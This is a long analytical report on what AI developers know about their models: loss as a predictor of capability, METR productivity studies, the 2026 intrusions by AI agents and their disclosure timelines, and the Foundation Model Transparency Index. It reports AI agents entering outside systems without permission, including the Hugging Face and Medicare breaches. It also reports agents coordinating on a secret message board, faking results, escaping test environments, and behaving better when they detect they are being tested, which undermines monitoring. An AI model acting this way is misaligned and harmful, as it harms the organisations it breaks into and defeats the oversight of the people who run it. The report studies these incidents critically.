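- It misses progress outside pre-training, including the large gains from having models reason step by step.
- No one knows the lowest possible loss. Some of any text is unpredictable, and as models approach that floor, smaller reductions in loss will mean larger gains in ability.

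The omission of later training is probably the most serious. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese report on his article, gives the numbers:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
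| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers, to make o1 and o3 much more capable than GPT-4o, but the loss hardly changed. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was clearly the better model. Kaplan also worries that companies could game a limit by training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model, or by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The company had evidently not found all the flaws in its training material before using it.

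Losses are hard to compare between companies because their models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total penalty of 200, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their losses, or penalties per token, are 0.8 and 1.0, a gap larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI changed its own method of splitting text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published chart may not correct for this. Microsoft avoided the problem by running one of its models on OpenAI's test text, split into the same tokens. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Most companies can't do this because they have no access to OpenAI's private code. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, therefore suggested dividing the total penalty by the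 length of the text in bytes, which does not depend on how a model splits it.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a low loss doesn't guarantee correct answers. For example, on ten questions with two options each, a model that assigns the right option a 51% probability every time gets all ten right, with an average loss of 0.67. A model that assigns the right option 95% on nine questions and 40% on the last gets one wrong, but its average loss is only 0.14. Loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy, so a sufficiently confident model can have a lower loss despite making more mistakes.

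Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range would take a developer about five or six months at the new pace, compared with around three years at the old one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed company that pre-training still has room to improve.

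The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend in the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it's possible, since the test set is small. He also questions whether lower loss caused the jump in mathematics, because almost everything about these models was improving at the same time. The chart has only 13 models, so the recent slope must be based on few of them. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI doing some of the work.

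None of these objections undermines his admission of ignorance. If loss is a poor guide to ability, OpenAI knows even less about what its next model will do than the essay suggests.

### Whether a model behaves as well as its tests suggest

Developers can at least test a finished model, but the results are becoming harder to interpret, as Anthropic found with Model 2. Tests of a model's behaviour are also less reliable because the model may detect that it is being tested and act differently.

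According to IT之家, Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fall as the underlying model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Larger models may behave better, but Kaplan cautions that models are also getting better at telling when they are being evaluated, so some of the improvement may be limited to tests. An outsider with all four system cards would face the same uncertainty as Anthropic's staff.

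Staff can also read a model's chain of thought, but this may become less useful. Kaplan concedes that more capable pre-trained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought when told to. He still thinks developers can catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as tampering with a test, if they improve the monitoring models along with the monitored ones. Pachocki expects the main current methods of auditing a model's behaviour to deteriorate further. Senior scientists at two rival companies thus agree on the direction, even though each has a commercial reason to sound in control.

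### Programmers who thought AI made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a METR study by Becker, Rush and colleagues, tested whether experience with a tool is a good guide to whether it saves time. The tools in the study are now long out of date, but its findings about people's judgement are still useful.

METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects in the study. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do on those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because the same programmers worked both with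 and without AI, the result couldn't simply reflect better programmers choosing AI.

Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced their time by 20%. In fact, jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the whole 95% confidence interval, from 2% to 39% longer, is a slowdown.

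Economists predicted that AI would reduce the time taken by 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%, so both groups were further off than the programmers themselves. However, the programmers in the study knew their projects extremely well and had to meet high standards, which left AI less to contribute, so the result doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general, even in early 2025.

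METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Programmers who returned from the original study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the experiment alone doesn't establish that AI saved time.

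METR distrusted these estimates. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some jobs because they did not want to do them without AI. AI presumably helps most on those jobs, so leaving them out makes it look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off people who expected to work more slowly without AI. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it unclear how much time to count towards each job. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that it needed a different study design to find out by how much.

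The direction of the effect has probably changed, but the gap between feeling and measurement is now harder to study, because the people who like AI too much to work without it are the ones whose impressions most need checking. The impressions of AI developers' own staff need checking too. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the exact question behind a staff survey on productivity, and to say how long people had spent answering it and what senior individuals such as Kaplan believed. Even after METR's investigation, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish could write only that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", as Boston 25 News reported.

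### Organisations that buy what they cannot inspect

The programmers could at least read the code that AI wrote for them and judge its quality. Many deployers have less information. *LLMs in the Real World* describes an emergency call centre in a US city of 900,000 people that had introduced automatic translation of texts to 911. The software company behind the feature advertised 55 languages and built it on Microsoft's Azure service. According to the centre's staff, Microsoft did not give access to the model or its training data. The software company had not given them any test results either, and nobody was measuring whether the system made responses quicker, which was its stated aim.

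In September 2025, two of the researchers visited the centre with colleagues who spoke Arabic and Nepali, and both colleagues had trouble using the system. It was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The Nepali-speaking colleague wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

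In an emergency, neither person would be likely to spot a translation mistake. The dispatcher sees the original message and the translation but usually can't read the original. The caller isn't told that a machine is translating, or which language it has detected. The dispatcher could therefore mistake a bad translation for a strange message from a confused caller.

Much of this information was already available. Researchers take for granted that language models do worse in languages with less training data and on kinds of text they weren't trained on, and any Nepali speaker in the area could have explained how people text. Nobody had put the two together before the launch. The state had detailed requirements for buying AI, but city departments had no equivalent policy, so the centre lacked the expertise to know what to ask. This gap can be closed fairly quickly, since an afternoon with two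 native speakers exposed problems that the centre could have looked for before signing the contract.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that share a workspace with people. The company would have to show that its robots are safe even if the agent deliberately sabotages the code. Engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. Barrett and colleagues think customers would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the AI model, which they could build into their own, but developers do not currently make these available.

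Such a document would help only if someone at the company understood it. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI can now produce safety documents that look coherent even though no one has understood the argument. They propose testing whether the decision-maker can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They have designed such tests but not yet tried them on real decision-makers, so it is not known whether executives would agree to take them or be able to pass them.

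### MacKenzie's certainty trough and Lahsen's reply

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a similar pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. He plotted people's uncertainty about the missiles' accuracy against their distance from the production of that knowledge. Those closest, who built and tested the guidance systems, knew how many assumptions went into each figure and were moderately uncertain. Those further away, who were committed to the missile programme but only used its results, were the most confident. Uncertainty was highest among people alienated from the institutions involved or committed to a rival technology, such as bombers. MacKenzie called the dip in the middle of the curve the certainty trough.

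The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen tested this idea on climate modelling in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) by observing modellers and interviewing them and other atmospheric scientists. She objected that a single scale of distance was too simple, because climate modellers build some parts of a model and use parts that others have built, so they are both producers and users. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than certain users at identifying their models' shortcomings, partly because they had invested so much in them. Meteorologists who worked mainly with weather observations could be more critical.

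MacKenzie's account fits what developers say about their next models. Pachocki, who is as close to the production of a model as anyone, admits he cannot predict what it will do, and Kaplan raises doubts about his own company's scores. The public officials in *LLMs in the Real World*, who deploy language systems and may not know the systems' limitations, probably belong near the bottom of the trough. Pachocki has a reason to emphasise uncertainty, because he is arguing for limits on development, but past unexpected abilities and disappointing training runs suggest he is right to be uncertain.

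Lahsen's account fits better once people start using the systems. AI developers' staff use their models to build the next ones, so they are both producers and users, even more so than the climate modellers she studied. In METR's trial, machine learning researchers overestimated the benefit of AI by more than the programmers did. This is evidence against MacKenzie's idea that people nearer to the technology see its limits more clearly, but only weak evidence, because the researchers had not necessarily built the tools in the trial. At the call centre there was no single producer to consult. Microsoft, the software company and the city each had part of the system, and Arabic and Nepali speakers from a victim support programme found the faults.

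Lahsen's version is therefore the better guide overall, because it allows that different people are the best judges of different things. Developer staff are probably the best judges of how uncertain the next model's abilities are. On whether a system saves time or works for the people it is meant to serve, a controlled trial or a knowledgeable outsider with access to the product is likely to be more reliable than the company that made it or the customer who chose it.

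## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents: who knew, and when

Developers can also be slow to learn what their systems have already done. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that their AI agents had entered outside computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by taking actions itself, such as running programs or visiting websites. In the best-documented cases, the developer was testing the agents or using them internally, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

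The table shows how quickly knowledge of harm spread in these incidents. It lists the published dates, all in 2026, with the detection lag (from the start of the event to its discovery) and the disclosure lag (from discovery to announcement).

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to victim or government | Public disclosure | Detection lag | Disclosure lag | Event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
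| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Victim already knew | 16 July (victim), 21 July (OpenAI) | 9 days | 1 day | 5 days |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | 1–12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | 43–54 days | 29–40 days (government), up to 54 (public) | Up to 97 days |
| OpenAI: outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | Unknown | By 25 September | Minutes | Up to 5 days | Up to 5 days |
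| OpenAI: New South Wales | Unknown | Unknown | Within 48 hours | By 6 October | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Unknown | Unknown | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| Anthropic: fourth case | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 10 September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google | May | Unknown | Unknown | September, after a press report | Unknown | Unknown | 93–152 days |
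| Meta | August or earlier | Unknown | Unknown | August or later | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The Medicare dates are Australian. The break-in happened early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The gap between the break-in and the notice was 83 days within one time zone, but counting from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the notice gives 84.

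### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but didn't know which model was behind them. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it also reported the attack to law enforcement as the work of an unknown party.

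OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. It traced the attack to its own agents by the following day and announced this on 21 July. The public therefore knew about the attack four days before OpenAI knew it was responsible, so OpenAI was not hiding its role during that time. Hugging Face knew what the attacker had done but not who it was, and OpenAI had not connected its records of its agents' activity to the attack.

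But OpenAI could have known sooner. Its technical report of 26 August dates unexpected communication between its agents to May, and says that agents caused an outage of shared internal software in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as showing that the company had missed, and failed to act on, several warning signs. OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). So some staff knew that the monitoring had gaps, even if nobody knew what it was missing. Counting from the first signs in May, OpenAI took between 50 and 80 days to recognise how serious the problem was.

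The one-day disclosure lag also makes OpenAI look more forthcoming than it was, because its first announcement left a lot out. On 30 July, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI had added four services to the list of those its agent had accessed. On 5 August, the company revealed at a security conference that the agents had coordinated on a secret message board. The full report came 37 days after OpenAI had traced the attack. In an accompanying summary, OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an unreleased internal research model, whose abilities people outside the company learned about partly because of the attack.

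Outside researchers were able to check some of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe working at OpenAI's premises for six days. They state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. That period excludes both the warning signs in May and the days when OpenAI discovered its own role, so OpenAI is the only source for the nine-day detection lag in the table. There is no particular reason to doubt the figure, but a company under investigation would have reasons both to report it accurately and to make it look favourable.

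### The Australian Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agency Services Australia runs a website with statistics about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November after a senator requested them.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for cybersecurity tips from the public. The company wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information.

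The news then travelled slowly inside the government. Staff checked the inbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. In the messages, staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. By 24 September the government had made the breach public, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

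If OpenAI learned of the break-in on 12 August, the 97 days from the event to 24 September divide as follows:

- 54 days when neither OpenAI nor the government knew;
- 29 days when OpenAI knew and the government did not;
- 14 days when the government had the email and the public knew nothing.

OpenAI may have learned of it up to 11 days earlier, since it has said only that it found out in August, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. If so, OpenAI stayed silent for longer after finding out, but the time before it knew would still be the largest part of the delay.

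OpenAI had the evidence in its own records all along, but nobody had looked. There are far too many records for people to read, so OpenAI uses AI models to search them. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the search covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. How long a developer takes to learn what its agents have done therefore depends a good deal on how much it is willing to spend on searching.

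Services Australia had even less chance of discovering the breach by itself. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might not have come to light without OpenAI's email. Hugging Face, a technology company, caught its intruder within days. When the victim is a statistics website run by a benefits agency, the AI's developer may be the only one able to report the intrusion.

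### OpenAI's reasons and the inquiry's criticism

On 6 October, in Sydney, Kwon explained the 29-day delay to the Australian parliament's joint select committee on AI. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the organisations affected. He conceded that this was a mistake and that the company should have informed them much sooner. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, a Polish report that draws on the BBC, adds that nobody went straight to ministers because OpenAI's staff had treated the breach as a technical problem and had wanted to deal with their technical counterparts.

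OpenAI had understandable reasons for wanting the facts first. Its review was turning up many cases, and it has now notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. An early warning can also be wrong about what an intruder took. But in July OpenAI had announced its role in the Hugging Face attack within about a day of discovering it, then filled in the details over the next five weeks. The main difference was that Hugging Face had already made the attack public and gone to the police. This suggests that OpenAI could act on partial information when it had a strong reason to, and that it didn't feel the same pressure in August.

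The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Much of the criticism was about how OpenAI gave notice as well as when. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, relaying the Guardian, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister in person on 1 September, nine days before the email. Critics asked why the company had not raised the breach at that meeting. Altman may not have known about it by then, but that would raise concerns about how information moves inside OpenAI. Kwon told the committee that he did not think staff had used AI to write the email. The Guardian then reported that staff had used it for parts of the text and that people had reviewed the final version.

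Kwon promised that OpenAI would in future notify victims even before it fully understood an incident. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report, and acknowledged that the decision to notify was currently up to them. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review, including mandatory reporting. It published the recommendations but not the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The government may have good security reasons for withholding the findings, but without them the best public record of the case is a set of emails requested by a senator.

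### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations, in incidents going back to April. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) covered this announcement and OpenAI's. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of interaction records after the Hugging Face attack. If that search is how Anthropic found the three breaches, it learned of them after 16 July and told the public within two weeks. The earliest breach would then have gone unnoticed for at least roughly eleven weeks, and most of the delay in disclosure would again be because the company didn't know.

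The search in July missed one case. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on 10 September that Anthropic had found a fourth case of a model accessing another organisation's systems without authorisation. In October, Orr gave an assurance that Anthropic had looked for intrusions into Australian government systems and found none. That is some evidence that there were none, but the search could have missed other cases too.

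Google confirmed in September that it had had an incident in May, three to five months earlier, and only after a press report. The published dates don't show whether Google knew for most of that time or had only just found out, and the two possibilities would call for quite different remedies. Meta's case is dated only to August. NPR mentions that Meta, like Anthropic, said it had found its systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have.

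One disclosure seems to have led to others. Hugging Face published first, OpenAI admitted its involvement five days later, and Anthropic checked its records and announced its own breaches nine days after that. By 5 August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) was reporting further unauthorised actions by both companies' models during security evaluations. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, as victims of break-ins often prefer to, the earlier incidents might have gone unreported for much longer.

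### Incidents that never reached the public

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the complaint gives some idea of how many incidents the table omits. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public by then, but had told investigators about more than 80. If both numbers are right, the public had heard about no more than a third of the incidents OpenAI had counted. Not all of these were successful attacks on outsiders, and no court has tested the allegations.

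Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigation. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with his office, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. The second point is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it doesn't explain the difference between 27 and 80.

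California is asking for an injunction and for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than OpenAI spends on its record search in a day. Courts can count violations in other ways, so the total could be much higher, but an injunction would probably matter more.

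Other counts differ widely because they measure different things. METR had documented 44 incidents across several developers by the time of the Hugging Face reports, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In some, agents faked results or acted against their users' intentions. In others, they broke out of test environments. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, many of which may be trivial. Until someone publishes a common definition, outsiders can't tell whether the known intrusions are most of the serious ones or a small fraction. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models involved and their training data.

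### Whether the news now travels faster

OpenAI's recent record looks much better than its record over the summer. Kwon said the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to notify the New South Wales government of another breach within 48 hours. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

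Some of the improvement may not be real, because when Kwon spoke on 6 October, he could describe an incident from late September only if OpenAI had found it quickly. On the Medicare timetable, the victim of an incident on 20 September would not be told until 12 December. Real-time monitoring should still make detection faster, and the faster notice to New South Wales is a real change in behaviour. But summer and autumn can't be compared fairly until developers have finished searching the autumn's records.

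People have also begun to suspect AI agents of things they probably didn't do. In November, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation regulator. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on television that a contact in the technology industry believed a superintelligence could be responsible, though he also said he was 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that investigators have pointed to ordinary causes, such as a router installation and a software bug, and that neither officials nor the companies have reported any evidence of malicious activity. Some people may have found the rumour plausible because developers' agents had broken into outside systems that summer, and the public had heard about it weeks or months later.

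## What developers publish: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Developers announced the intrusions of 2026 one at a time, often because someone else had disclosed them first. They also routinely publish information about their models in system cards, technical reports and usage policies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much they publish. A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many tasks, so the term covers frontier models as well as smaller and cheaper ones.

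Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run the index, which is based at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). They published editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. There doesn't appear to be a 2026 edition. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) is the December 2025 edition, which a journal published in 2026. That edition covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, so it does not include Claude Mythos or GPT-6 Astra.

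### How the index turns disclosure into a number

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Of these, 34 concern the inputs to a model, such as data, computing power and labour; 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and 36 concern what happens after release. Each indicator has a written standard and an example of an answer that would meet it. A company gets one point for each standard it meets, for a maximum score of 100.

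The team asked each of 23 companies to write a report addressing every indicator for its main model. Seven agreed, and the team wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, by searching the companies' websites, papers and regulatory filings. Two researchers scored each report separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its scores and could contest them or supply more information. On average, companies clarified or added to their answers on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost 10 points.

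For the six companies that sent no report, the team also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, while the researchers did better on an average of 8. The agent also returned a lot of irrelevant material, so people had to check its work. Specialists can therefore spend weeks looking for information and still miss it, even when it is on a public website.

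One indicator covers disclosure of the five largest sources of data from a company's own products that it used to build the model. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* gives IBM the point. IBM answered that it does not use customers' prompts on watsonx, its AI platform for businesses, to train its Granite models. A company can thus meet the standard by disclosing that it doesn't do something.

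Another indicator covers how the developer acquires its data, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI no point for it. OpenAI had supplied a sentence from a system card. It lists public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. The sentence is vague. For example, it doesn't mention whether OpenAI trained the model on text written by other AI models, which the index treats as a separate method. A company that scores zero on an indicator may therefore have disclosed something, but too little to meet the standard.

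### The scores

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. IBM came top in 2025 with 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. The institutes that house the index have partnerships with IBM and Google. The researchers state that the partnerships did not affect the results, and they publish every company's answers, so readers can check IBM's points one by one.

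The large American developers scored close together in the middle of the index: Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, but Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that it coordinates their disclosures. They suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score and gain little from a high one. Anthropic and OpenAI are especially alike, with the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Anthropic gets a point on all but two of the indicators where OpenAI does.

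Companies are most secretive about four subjects:

- **Training data.** Companies earned 15% of the available points for describing the size and make-up of their data, and 31% for describing how they acquired it.
- **Computing power.** They earned 26%. Only IBM and Writer, which makes AI for businesses, disclosed how much computation they had used. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact.
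- **Usage.** They earned 25%, and no company gave detailed figures on how much people use its main model.
- **Impact.** They earned 29% for information such as which businesses and governments use the model.

By contrast, companies earned 69% for their acceptable use policies, which set out how customers may use a model. They are more open about these rules than about what they put into their models.

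Releasing a model's weights does not make up for this. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their main models but scored only 32 and 26.

### How much of the decline is real

The average score fell about 17 points, from 57.93 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the research team's own summary, reported the fall in its headline. But the companies, the indicators and the way the team collected information all changed between the two editions.

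The index scored nine companies in both years, so comparing only those nine removes the effect of changes in which companies were included. The 2024 scores below for AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic and Google come from adding up the changes the researchers report.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
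| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| **Average** | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** | |

The change in which companies were scored accounts for all but about 6 points of the 17-point fall. The five developers that left the index had averaged 62.6 in 2024, while the four that joined in 2025 averaged 21.5. Those that left included the top scorer of 2024, a coalition led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow.

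The collection method also affects the comparison. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, which let them publish facts that no search could have found. Anthropic and Mistral did not write their own in 2025. Without those two, the average falls only about 2 points, from 56.0 to 54.1. Leaving them out probably overcorrects, because a company that stops writing reports may have become less open. Mistral also changed its main model from an open-weight one to a closed one, which is a real loss of transparency.

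Even the 2-point figure depends heavily on which companies are in the average. IBM and Writer improved a great deal, while the scores of the other five companies that wrote their own reports fell by an average of 12 points.

The effect of changing the indicators is harder to remove, since only nine stayed exactly the same, while the team adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Many of the standards became stricter. In 2024 a company could get a point for clearly describing several of its model's capabilities, even if the description was incomplete. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for. Stanford CRFM's *IBM*, a record of how the team applied the earlier standards, shows that an incomplete list of data selection rules would also have earned a point. Other standards became easier. Companies now need to name only their five largest data sources, and they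 can get some points by explaining that another company holds the information. If a company published the same facts in both years, its score could have risen or fallen, though a fall seems more likely.

The companies' answers are therefore the best evidence of a decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. Neither company disclosed the equivalent in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model, although it had published a detailed one for Llama 2. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 submitted a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

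The rise from 37 to 58 in the previous edition also needs careful interpretation, because the team searched for public information itself in 2023 and first asked companies for reports in 2024. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that facts companies released during the process added 14.2 points to the average score. The public gained those facts, but companies released them because the researchers asked.

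Several of the largest developers clearly became more secretive between 2024 and 2025, while IBM and Writer became more open. The 17-point figure is a poor measure of either change.

### Why staying silent is not more costly

Economists have a well-known reason to expect companies to disclose information voluntarily. In Akerlof's market for used cars, good cars go unsold because buyers can't recognise them. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately considered sellers who can prove the quality of what they sell. They concluded that silence would "unravel" as sellers chose to disclose.

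Suppose companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each company can prove its quality for free, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every company is silent, buyers assume the average, 50. Companies above 50 can get a better price by proving their quality, so they do. Buyers then work out that the remaining silent companies average only 25, which gives those between 25 and 50 a reason to disclose as well. The average for silent companies then falls to 12.5, and the process repeats until only the worst company has nothing to gain by disclosing.

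This works only if disclosure is cheap. If disclosing costs c, a company of quality t gets t − c by disclosing and the silent companies' average, t/2, by staying silent. It is indifferent between the two when t = 2c. At a cost of 20, every company below 40 stays silent, and at a cost of 50 or more, no company discloses.

Disclosure can be very expensive for AI developers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company that describes its training data may be sued if the data contains copyrighted, private or illegal material. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. The description may also help competitors.

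Buyers also have to notice the silence and draw the right conclusion. Suppose only half of them do, and the other half still assume a quality of 50. If the price is the average of the two groups' guesses, the worst third of companies can stay silent. Most people who use a chatbot have probably never wondered what its developer left out of the system card. Those who have wondered may not care enough to switch, because much of what the index covers, such as water use or data workers' pay, affects people other than the customer.

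Two more conditions are doubtful. The first is that buyers know the company has the information, since otherwise it might be silent because it has nothing to disclose. IBM and Writer report that they lack information from their business customers about how much, and for what, the customers use the models. Developers also can't disclose abilities they haven't discovered. The second is that buyers can check a claim, since otherwise a bad company could make the same claim as a good one. Outsiders usually can't check how a company trained its model.

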